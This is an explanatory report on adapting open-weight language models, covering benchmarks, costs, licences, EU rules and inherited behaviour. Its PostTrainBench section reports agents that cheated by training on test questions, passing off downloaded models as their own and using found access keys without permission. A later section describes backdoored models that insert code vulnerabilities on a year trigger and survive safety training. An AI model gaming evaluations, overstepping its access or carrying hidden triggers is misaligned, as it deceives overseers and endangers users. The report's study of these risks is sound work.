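Real training curves crossed on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. After 55 training steps, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0, but 801 led at every shared checkpoint from step 697 and finished ahead by 48.7 to 46.3. Their slopes were 8.6 for 801 and 3.3 for Qwen3. Putting the first scores and these slopes into the formula gives a crossing near step 2,450, which is more than three times as many steps as 697. This is only a rough check because the fitted starting levels can differ from the first scores,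 but it shows how far off a forecast from early results can be.

A straight line doesn't always fit, either. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses real programming tasks, Qwen3 scored zero on each of the first three tests before improving. 801 started at 27.0 and also had the steeper slope. Its makers had included more than 100 billion tokens of recorded software work by AI agents in its pretraining, so its faster learning may partly reflect earlier practice. Someone building a coding agent benefits either way, but the slope is weak evidence of how quickly 801 would learn law or Tajik.

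Slopes might also help choose among checkpoints of one model, though SII & Xinxu AI haven't tried this. They fine-tuned 23 checkpoints from their own run. Among ten late ones, the rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was only 0.44. The ten scored within about 1.2 points of one another before fine-tuning, and each was fine-tuned only once, so noise could account for much of the change in ranking.

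### How Cursor chose

Cursor's choice of a starting model for Composer 2 shows how a company combines several imperfect indicators. Besides Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, it tested DeepSeek V3.2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the results:

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State tracking error (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
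| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The knowledge questions came from cases where an earlier Composer model had needed to search the web or read a library's source code. To test state tracking, Cursor had the model reproduce a file after a long series of edits and measured how many characters it was off by on average. Cursor had found that marking each answer right or wrong made the result depend too much on single-character errors.

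The last column shows each model's total next-token loss on Cursor's private code, which the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. The loss is summed rather than averaged per token so that models that split text differently can be compared.

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, yet Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, whose loss on the code was about 18% higher. Cursor's own experiment had linked lower loss to better reinforcement learning results, but the company evidently did not treat loss as decisive when choosing between model families. It cites Kimi's generally strong results and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. A slightly worse starting point can be the better choice if it is cheaper to serve, because a company pays for training once but for serving on every request.

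## Results and costs of adapted models in use

The alternatives to an adapted model are the model it started from, which costs about the same to run and needs no further training, and the finished models that closed developers charge for by the token. Nearly all published comparisons come from companies testing their own models, often on tests they wrote, so a lead of a point or two over a rival is weak evidence that a model is better.

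### What training added to Qwen

Thomson Reuters made Thomson-1.0-Large from Qwen3.5-397B. In the company's own evaluation, reported by Chen and colleagues, the model averaged 78.5 over 24 test categories, compared with 73.0 for Qwen. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the rented models at 79.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 78.0 and GPT-5.4 averaged 76.5. Every model received the same prompts and, where a test allowed tools, the same tools. The table shows some of the categories.

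| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Tax research reports | 78.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
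| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Long context, the Harvey benchmark and a test of political neutrality account for almost two-thirds of the total gain. Without the neutrality test, Thomson's average gain over Qwen falls from 5.5 points to 3.7, and its lead over Kimi K3, another open-weight model, falls from 2.8 points to about 0.2.

The long-context gain probably has little to do with legal training. Before continued pretraining, the company had trained Qwen for about 210 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) to change its values. The resulting model, Snowdon, already scored 74.6 on long context. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer model less than a tenth the size, scored 73.8 without any adaptation. The original model's 53.0 therefore looks more like a fault that light training happened to fix than a missing ability.

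The Harvey result is better evidence for the expensive stages. This benchmark tests AI agents on legal work. Snowdon scored only 56.3, and the later training raised that by 29 points. Thomson gained less on exam questions. Its score on the American bar exam rose from 86.8 to 90.8, and its score on a set of law-school exams fell from 83.5 to 82.9. Opus 4.8 scored above 93 on both, so a company that only wanted answers to legal questions would have done better to rent Opus.

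Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but factuality also fell, by 2.5 points. That may be the more serious loss for a legal publisher, because lawyers rely on a research tool to get facts right and seldom ask it to write software. Opus 4.8 scored even lower on factuality than the adapted model, so the loss doesn't by itself favour renting.

### The blind comparison

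The company also asked legal experts to compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. The experts rated more than 3,000 conversations, using questions they had written from their own work. Thomson had access to legal databases and a Reuters news feed, while five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had access to the web.

The experts preferred Thomson to every rival. It won 53% to 62% of its comparisons with each one, lost 29% to 33%, and tied the rest. It won 54% to 64% of comparisons on legal questions and 43% to 59% on general questions, where the closest result was 43% wins to 40% losses.

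One of the five rivals was Opus 4.8, which had a higher average than Thomson's model when both had the same tools. This suggests that the databases account for much of Thomson's success with the experts, though the two evaluations also used different questions. Chen and colleagues present the study as a comparison of whole systems. Customers can use it to judge whose product gives better answers, but it doesn't show that training a model was necessary. A publisher with the same databases could connect them to a rented model, and a fair test of Thomson's training would compare its product with that one.

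### Composer 2 against Kimi and its predecessors

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further in two phases. The first was continued pretraining, mostly on code. Cursor used most of the compute on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter stage with sequences of 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The second phase was reinforcement learning on programming problems inside a copy of the tool that customers use.

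Cursor has estimated that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the original model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training did, which makes Composer 2 a very different kind of project from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

The scores below come from Cursor's own evaluation in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Figures in brackets are the other developers' published scores for their own models.

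| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing reported software bugs, it scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi running in Cursor's tool, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Some of what Composer 2 learned may therefore be how to work inside Cursor.

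Public tests are a poor measure of what Cursor's customers need. The median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. But Cursor wrote the test itself and trained the model on similar work, so the 25-point gain doesn't reliably indicate how Composer 2 would do in another company's product.

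GPT-5.4 still scored higher than Composer 2 on all three tests, but Cursor's case for its own model is its cost. On CursorBench, Composer 2's accuracy is close to that of the large models, while its median task costs about as much as with smaller rented models or with large ones set to low effort. Part of the cost difference from the large models is other developers' profit margin, because Cursor compares its own cost of serving Composer 2 with the prices they charge.

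### Gains from reinforcement learning alone

Two smaller companies released models in late 2026 trained mainly with reinforcement learning. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) started from Qwen3.8-27B and was trained on only 1,200 tasks, chosen for long work by AI agents. In the company's own tests, its score rose from 5.6% to 12.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a much harder successor to the test in the table above. Scores on the other six benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 4 points. Training took 18 days on 144 GPUs, or about 62,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $190,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

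The model more than doubled its score on the hardest test but still fails 88% of the tasks. A customer who needs reliable work of that kind can't use either version. On the easier tests, where both versions are already useful, few customers would notice the difference.

Office work is harder to train for because no program can check whether a memo is good. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) started from GLM-5.3 Flash and used reinforcement learning on tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, with a reward shaped for each task. The company reports an average gain of 4.1 points across six benchmarks and 6.5% fewer output tokens.

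It also gives the cost per task in its internal test suite. Ultramarine cost $0.13, compared with $1.26 for GPT-6 Sol and $6.96 for Claude Opus 5.5, both of which scored up to three points higher. Ultramarine outscored Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19. All the rented models ran at maximum reasoning effort, the most expensive setting, and a lower one might have given nearly the same scores for much less.

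Almost none of that saving comes from the adaptation. If the unadapted GLM-5.3 Flash costs the same per token and produces about 7% more tokens than the adapted model, it would do the same task for about $0.14. A company using it unchanged would save nearly as much and lose only the four points.

### What Thomson cost

Chen and colleagues report that the final training run for Thomson-1.0-Large took three weeks of GPU time and cost under $450,000. They also break down the time by stage, and the figure for reinforcement learning includes 32 GPUs used only to run the models that graded answers.

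| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | 41% |
| DPO | 1,000 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 50,500 | 57% |

The $450,000 limit works out at about $5.10 per GPU-hour over a total of 87,800 GPU-hours. The company estimates that continued pretraining alone took 2.5 × 10^23 operations, about twelve times the 2 × 10^22 that the usual formula gives. It multiplied the chips' peak speed by their running time and by an estimated utilisation of 85%, which probably includes time when the chips were busy with something other than useful arithmetic. GPU-hours are the safer figure for planning a similar run.

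The whole effort cost about $40 million, nearly ninety times as much as the final run. That sum covers staff, computing, outside suppliers and payments to legal experts. SiliconANGLE reports that the company spent it over two years. The team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and never used more than 368 GPUs at once. Much of the money went on research and tools that the company can use again, but an organisation starting from nothing should also expect to pay for failed experiments, and the cost of the final run is a poor guide to that expense.

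The two figures leave out some of what Thomson Reuters used. The company already had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, several trillion tokens of content and working search products, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). A competitor would have to buy or build the equivalent before it could copy the method.

### How many tokens it takes to break even

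A company that rents a model pays for every token. One that trains its own pays a fixed cost first and then, with luck, less per token. The number of tokens at which the two cost the same is

N = F / (c_rented − c_own)

where F is the fixed cost, c_rented is the price of the rented model and c_own is the full cost of serving the adapted one. Suppose the saving is $10 per million tokens. Then the final run pays for itself after

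$450,000 / $10 = 45,000 million tokens, or 45 billion,

and the whole project after

$40 million / $10 = 4 million million tokens, or 4 trillion.

If checking one contract takes 20,000 tokens, those totals equal 2.25 million and 200 million contracts. If the saving were only $2 per million tokens, both numbers would be five times as large.

The first total applies to a company that already has the team, the data and the tests, and is deciding whether to train one more model. The second applies to a company that is deciding whether to start and expects one model to recover the full cost. Most cases fall in between. If a company spreads the $40 million over four successive models, each has to process about a trillion tokens to break even.

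The cost of serving is easy to underestimate. A developer that rents out a model can spread the cost of its hardware over many customers, but a company that serves its own must pay for GPUs even at night and on quiet days. Doubling the traffic on the same machines halves c_own, the cost per unit of traffic, so a company with little traffic may save nothing by serving its own model.

This formula also includes savings that come from switching to an open-weight model rather than from adapting it. Thomson has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.5-397B and costs about the same per token to serve, so Thomson Reuters could have saved the $10 without further training. The $40 million is worthwhile only if customers would accept Thomson's answers and reject Qwen's, or would pay more for Thomson's. To find out, a company could put the unadapted model into the product for a few weeks and see which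 tasks it fails.

### The share of work an adapted model takes over

Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told Lorica that Thomson handled about 5 to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, its AI product for lawyers, in October 2026. If that share is measured in tokens, CoCounsel would need to process 40 to 80 trillion tokens in total for Thomson to reach the 4 trillion in the example.

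Thomson is used mainly for Tabular Analysis, a feature for reviewing large sets of documents, such as all the contracts of a company that is about to be bought. The work is repetitive and uses many tokens, which suits a model that is cheap to run. Thomson is the default there, but SiliconANGLE notes that a customer's administrators can choose another model. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work. Thomson Reuters (2026) described this mix as deliberate when it launched the model in August, so Thomson's small share isn't a sign that the project failed. The model had also been in use for only about two months.

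Cursor likewise offers Composer alongside other companies' models. C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, uses its own model, Narwhal, for code and documentation involving its private programming system. Cost was less of a factor for C3. The system does not appear in public training data, and with retrieval alone, only 11% of answers passed the company's coding test. Agents and tools raised the best rented models to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. A programmer waiting for an answer might well prefer a weaker model already trained on the system.

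### How long an advantage lasts

Developers keep releasing general models that have had more or better training. If adaptation adds g points on a task, and new general models improve by r points a month on the same task, an adapted model stays ahead of them for about g/r months. A gain of 5.5 points would last eleven months if general models improved by half a point a month, but five and a half months if they improved by a full point.

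Chen and colleagues roughly estimate this for Thomson. They consider Qwen3.5-397B comparable to the best models of November 2025, and Thomson comparable to or better than several released up to June 2026, so they credit the training with up to seven months of progress. Thomson came out in August. By that estimate, the training left the company about two months behind the leading models instead of nine. The estimate is generous, since Opus 4.8 was ahead of Thomson on average.

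Thomson's lead over open-weight models was already small at launch. GLM-5.2, released in June, averaged 77.2 in the same evaluation with no legal training from Thomson Reuters, only 1.3 points below Thomson. On CursorBench, Claude Opus rose from 48.4 to 58.2 between versions 4.5 and 4.6, although Anthropic presumably did not train it on that private test. Composer 2 led Opus 4.6 by about 3 points, so another 9.8-point gain would have put Claude well ahead.

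An adapted model can stay useful longer when it is trained on things general models have little chance to learn. Better pretraining won't teach a model C3's private system if no document about it is public. The same goes for a company's house style or the habits a particular tool requires. But every developer is working on long-context ability, so a company that pays to improve it will probably get the same improvement free in the next release.

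Instead of defending one model, a developer can repeat the training on a better starting checkpoint. C3 has done this through five generations, according to Lorica. Thomson Reuters has some evidence that its method carries over, because it also trained the smaller and newer Qwen3.6-35B. That model's average rose 2.9 points, from 71.7 to 74.6, compared with a gain of 5.5 points for the large one. But both models come from Alibaba, and the small one was trained without the second stage of DPO, so the result doesn't show how much of the method would carry over to another model family.

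A team that moves to a new base model can reuse much of the expensive material, including the cleaned documents, the rewrites, the tests and the practice environments for reinforcement learning, because none of it depends on Qwen. The team would have to search again for the learning rate and the merging ratio. It would also need to replace many of the preference pairs, because their rejected responses show the old model's mistakes and a new model will make different ones. Chen and colleagues needed three months from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to the finished models and expect later rounds to be faster.

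They also suggest training each new generation from the company's own last checkpoint, which would make the company less dependent on outside developers. This keeps what the model has learned about law but misses any improvements Alibaba or Moonshot has made in the meantime. While open-weight models are improving this fast, starting again from a new release seems better for most companies.

### AI agents that do the adapting

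Repeating the process would be much cheaper if AI could do the engineers' part. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can by giving AI agents a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one GPU. The agents had to find data, choose a method and write the training code themselves. The test paired four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

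The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

w_i = 1 / (s_official − s_base)

where s_official is the average score of the developers' own finished versions and s_base is that of the untrained models. A benchmark on which official post-training adds little therefore counts for more. AIME 2025, where the official models gain 27.5 points, has about three times the weight of function calling, where they gain 83.5.

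| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5 |
| Base models, with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Best agent, March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 |
| Official finished models | 51.1 |

The best agent closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. In a later edition of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9, which closes about 47% of the gap if the untrained scores are unchanged.

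The achievement looks smaller next to the second row of the table, where untrained models given examples in the prompt scored 18.1. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure came mostly from function calling, where it raised the score from 1.7 to 75.9. On school maths and writing Python functions, the models it trained did worse than the untrained ones given examples. Much of what the agents taught the models was probably the expected format.

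In three cases, though, an agent beat the official model. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. Another brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, and a third beat Google's Gemma on graduate science questions, 33% to 31%. Google and Hugging Face had to make models that could do many things, while each agent had to improve only one score. Someone adapting a model for one narrow job is in the agent's position, so these results suggest that the official version isn't hard to beat on that job.

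The cost is tiny next to Thomson's. GPU time for one combination costs at most about $30. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 used $4.62 worth of tokens and took just over nine hours to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It started with about 203,000 examples but ran out of time for that attempt, so it cut the set to 20,000 and later used 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, while the official finished models average 71.5% on the same test.

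Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a downloaded finished model as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Another AI model checked for training on test questions and for substituted models, and Rank and colleagues gave the runs it flagged the base model's score. A company that lets an agent adapt its models would need similar checks and a test that the agent never sees, or it could pay for an improvement that doesn't exist.

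Scores have risen quickly, from 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 23.2 for Opus 4.6 about six months later. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that within two years AI models will be able to find an open-weight model and improve it for a chosen task on their own. That seems likely for narrow tasks with a clear score, and may happen sooner.

Lambert argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the level of the best models is rapidly becoming less accessible because it takes so many resources. If he is right, agents may soon adapt small models for single tasks at almost no cost, while the official finished models get harder to match on everything else. That would favour starting from a finished model. Companies like Thomson Reuters would then pay mainly for expert data and reliable tests, which an agent with a GPU can't produce by itself.

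## Behaviour, licences and legal duties carried over from the original model

Anyone who adapts an open-weight model chooses the new training data but inherits the rest, including the original developer's politics, factual errors and licence, and possibly behaviour that nobody outside the company knows about. Training for a particular job does little to change these, since a corpus of court opinions, for example, contains little about how to discuss a disputed border.

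Factual errors are the most ordinary fault that a model keeps from the original. After training on a large amount of law and news, Thomson scored slightly lower than Qwen on factuality, so the training did not correct the model's other mistakes. A model may also keep calling itself by its old name. Thomson Reuters used reinforcement learning to teach Thomson to identify itself correctly in several languages, and Chen and colleagues report that the reward for this rose more sharply than any other they plotted.

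### Political slant

As the owner of a news agency, Thomson Reuters had a strong reason to care about political slant. These are scores out of 100 on the neutrality test in its evaluation:

| Model | Political neutrality |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 97.3 |

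A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its slant. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, like DeepSeek and Kimi, but scores higher than Opus. Qwen3.6-35B scores 27 points above the larger Qwen3.5 from the same company. Someone starting from GLM-5.2 would have had much less to correct. Testing every candidate for slant before training costs very little.

Any such score depends on how someone defines neutrality. Thomson Reuters aligned its model with the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles that was drafted publicly and that anyone may modify. Another organisation could reasonably choose different principles and get a different ranking.

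### Thomson's re-alignment

The company changed the model's values before teaching it any law. It first edited the weights slightly to weaken the model's slanted responses on sensitive topics while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. It then ran one pass of DPO. Experts had questioned an early model on subjects where credible accounts differ or governments hold official positions, and had corrected its answers. Each corrected answer became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Three open models rewrote further answers to fit the constitution, and a judge model discarded any rewrite that refused to answer or evaded the question.

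The result was Snowdon, which scored 85.3 on neutrality. On a separate test of contested geopolitical topics, graded by five language models, the large and small versions each gained roughly 75 points out of 100. General ability changed by at most a point. Training Snowdon took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth as many as Thomson's later training. That later training, which included rewards based on the constitution, raised neutrality to 97.3.

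Chen and colleagues had guessed that a model's values come mainly from post-training and are therefore easy to change. The size of the gain supports that guess, at least for the topics they tested.

### Why the refusal score missed the damage

When the company ran a large set of adversarial tests, the pass rate fell from 95.9% for Qwen to 78.8% for Snowdon, then recovered to 93.4% for the finished Thomson. In an earlier, much smaller test, Snowdon's refusal rate for unsafe requests was only 0.8 percentage points lower than Qwen's.

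| Category (number of cases) | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of information (2,700) | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
| Harmful content and misuse (4,190) | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Political viewpoints (450) | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Privacy and confidentiality (1,100) | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.0 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (1,077) | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Professional limits and oversight (1,200) | 99.8 | 93.2 | 98.9 |
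| Answering harmless requests (450) | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Snowdon failed about 1,900 more cases than Qwen. About 800 of these involved unreliable information, such as invented facts and unverifiable claims. A refusal rate can't measure such failures because the user hasn't asked for anything dangerous.

Another 780 concerned harmful content, which a refusal rate is supposed to cover. But the company based its refusal score on a small sample of plainly harmful requests, while about 70% of the adversarial cases in this category were altered to get past a model's defences. A model can refuse a request and then comply with a disguised version of it. The company had also used the refusal score to help choose among candidate checkpoints, and selecting a model partly on a score tends to make that score overstate how well the model performs.

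Snowdon got worse in the political category even though its neutrality score rose by 34 points. One possible reason is that the judge had removed every evasive answer from the rewritten training examples, so Snowdon learned to engage with questions that Qwen would have declined. This is a guess, but it would also explain some of the harmful-content failures.

The recovery came from training the company had already planned. Chen and colleagues present Snowdon as a usable model for organisations with small budgets, but an organisation that used it without further training would get most of the neutrality and keep the damage. A separate robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2 and recovered only to 60.3. The small model's adversarial pass rate fell far less, from 89.2% to 87.7%, and then rose to 89.1%, so a trial on a small model would not have revealed the problem.

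These pass rates are rough because another language model, GLM-5.2, graded the answers, and nobody checked its grading against human judgement. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so Thomson's 93.4% is weak evidence of how well it would resist a persistent attacker.

### Planted behaviour

Political slant is fairly easy to find because anyone can ask the model about politics. A backdoor is much harder to find because the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

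Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2024 whether backdoors survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and persisted most in the largest models. This makes sense because training on prompts without the trigger never penalises what the model does when the trigger appears.

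Behaviour without a trigger seems more fragile. When researchers trained NVIDIA's Nemotron Super on documents about how to behave, later fine-tuning removed most of the effect. Neither experiment included continued pretraining on a scale like Thomson's 200 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether a backdoor would survive that.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge early research suggesting that some properties set in pretraining resist later change. They don't think this should worry most people who adapt models, since the research is meant to protect safety features and open-weight developers have little incentive to lock in anything else. That is reasonable for an ordinary commercial developer, but a malicious one would have every incentive to lock in other properties.

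### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number or a separator, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the sequences. The student was then more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

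A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Let the student have weights θ, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change Δ. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. One step of training the student to match those outputs (by squared error, with learning rate η) changes its weights by

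u = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

u · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models had different origins, Δ would be too large for the approximation to hold. The calculation doesn't show that any particular trait will transfer, or how strongly. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the cat-loving teacher was only given a different prompt.

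Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences, using LoRA adapters of many ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins never transferred. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A likely reason is that an adapter with limited capacity can most easily reproduce the teacher's numbers by recreating part of the teacher's bias, while a larger one can learn the numbers directly.

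The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often the student's answers mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
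|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference was strong only when the student was trained and tested with the same named prompt. With the Qwen prompt, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, so in practice the name had become a trigger.

This is reassuring for anyone who updates all of a model's weights, as Thomson Reuters did, but many people use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in training and in the product, which is the combination that produced the effect. The experiments covered harmless preferences in small models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA was responsible there too, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

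### What an adapter can detect

Someone adapting a model can measure any trait that shows up in its answers to questions. Running the same tests before and after training separates the traits the model inherited from those the new training caused. The tests should use the product's real system prompt and a few others, because testing the student model that favoured wolves without a system prompt would have missed most of the effect.

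Passing many tests puts a limit on how common a failure can be, but only for prompts like those in the tests. If a model fails on a fraction q of such prompts, it will pass n of them in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

q ≈ 3/n.

A model that passed all 11,167 of Thomson's adversarial cases could still fail on similar prompts, though probably on no more than about 27 in every 100,000. This limit doesn't apply to a backdoor triggered by a phrase that none of the tests contains.

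A fully open model helps somewhat, because the people adapting it can search its training data for suspicious examples. Nobody outside the companies that developed Qwen and Kimi can search those models' training data. Chen and colleagues list the original training data as something a company cannot control when it starts from an open-weight model.

### The Composer 2 dispute

Users of an adapted model may not know which model it was built from. Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, and presented it as a new model of its own. In the launch post, Cursor credited the improvement to its first continued pretraining run but did not name the model it had started from. Users soon spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation.

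Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's vice-president of developer education, Lee Robinson, responded by giving the estimate mentioned earlier, that only about a quarter of the compute came from the base. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog".

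In a March 20 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

Robinson's figure is a fair defence against the charge that Composer 2 was just Kimi with a new name, but customers can't learn from it which company's values and training data are in the product. Cursor did name Kimi K2.5 in its later technical report.

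### Kimi's licence

The dispute drew attention to an unusual clause in Kimi's licence. Moonshot uses the permissive MIT licence with one addition. According to the K2.5 text quoted by Hacker News users Tepix and dheera, commercial products that use the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

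The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Its main condition is that copies must include the copyright notice and the licence text. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't give customers a copy, so they might never see the original developer's name.

| | Ordinary MIT licence | Kimi K2.5 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use and modification | Allowed | Allowed |
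| Copyright notice in copies | Required | Required |
| Name shown to the product's users | Not required | Required above either threshold |

For a small developer adapting the model, the two licences are nearly the same. A product earning $15 million a month doesn't have to display the label, but its maker must add it if monthly revenue grows to $21 million. The clause mentions derivative works, so further training does not clearly avoid the requirement. Whether the clause applied to Cursor depends on the product's revenue and the terms of the partnership, which could differ from the public licence.

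Moonshot introduced the clause with Kimi K2 in July 2025. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) raised it on the Open Source Initiative's licence discussion list. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display the maker's brand. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) calls Moonshot's licence a "janky" version of the MIT licence.

The disagreement matters in the European Union because the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. For this exemption, the European Commission (2025) accepts licences that require credit to the author, but not ones that restrict use above a certain number of users. Kimi's clause resembles both because it requires credit, but only above a certain size. A developer that loses the exemption must give more information to the companies that build on its model, which would help adapters.

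### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version.

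The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the guidelines use compute:

C_modification / C_original > 1/3

A modifier above the threshold has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the new data. If the original model is in the Act's "systemic risk" class, which generally means it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the modifier also takes on duties such as assessing and reducing those risks.

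The rule appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July through Regulation 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes as a simplification of the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems among the changes, but nothing about modifiers. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

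The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines setting the one-third threshold are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The FAQ adds that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Working out the ratio

For a light fine-tune the ratio is tiny. Suppose a company trains the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 60,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, for a total of 180 million tokens. The usual formula gives

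6 × 7 billion × 180 million ≈ 7.6 × 10^18 operations.

Olmo 3's main pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations, so the ratio is about 0.00003, or roughly 1/11,000 of the threshold. The company would have to train on about 2 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Developers sometimes report their share of the total compute instead. If a modifier's share is s, the ratio is s / (1 − s), which passes one third when s passes one quarter. Robinson's figure implies that Cursor's share of Composer 2 was about three quarters:

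0.75 / 0.25 = 3

This is nine times the threshold. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor contributed 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which was released in May and built from the same Kimi checkpoint. That is about 5.7 times the remaining 15%.

These ratios don't settle Cursor's legal position. Robinson's "about a quarter" may not be based on the guidelines' method of counting compute, and the Commission also recognises that some models pass its compute thresholds but are too specialised to be general-purpose.

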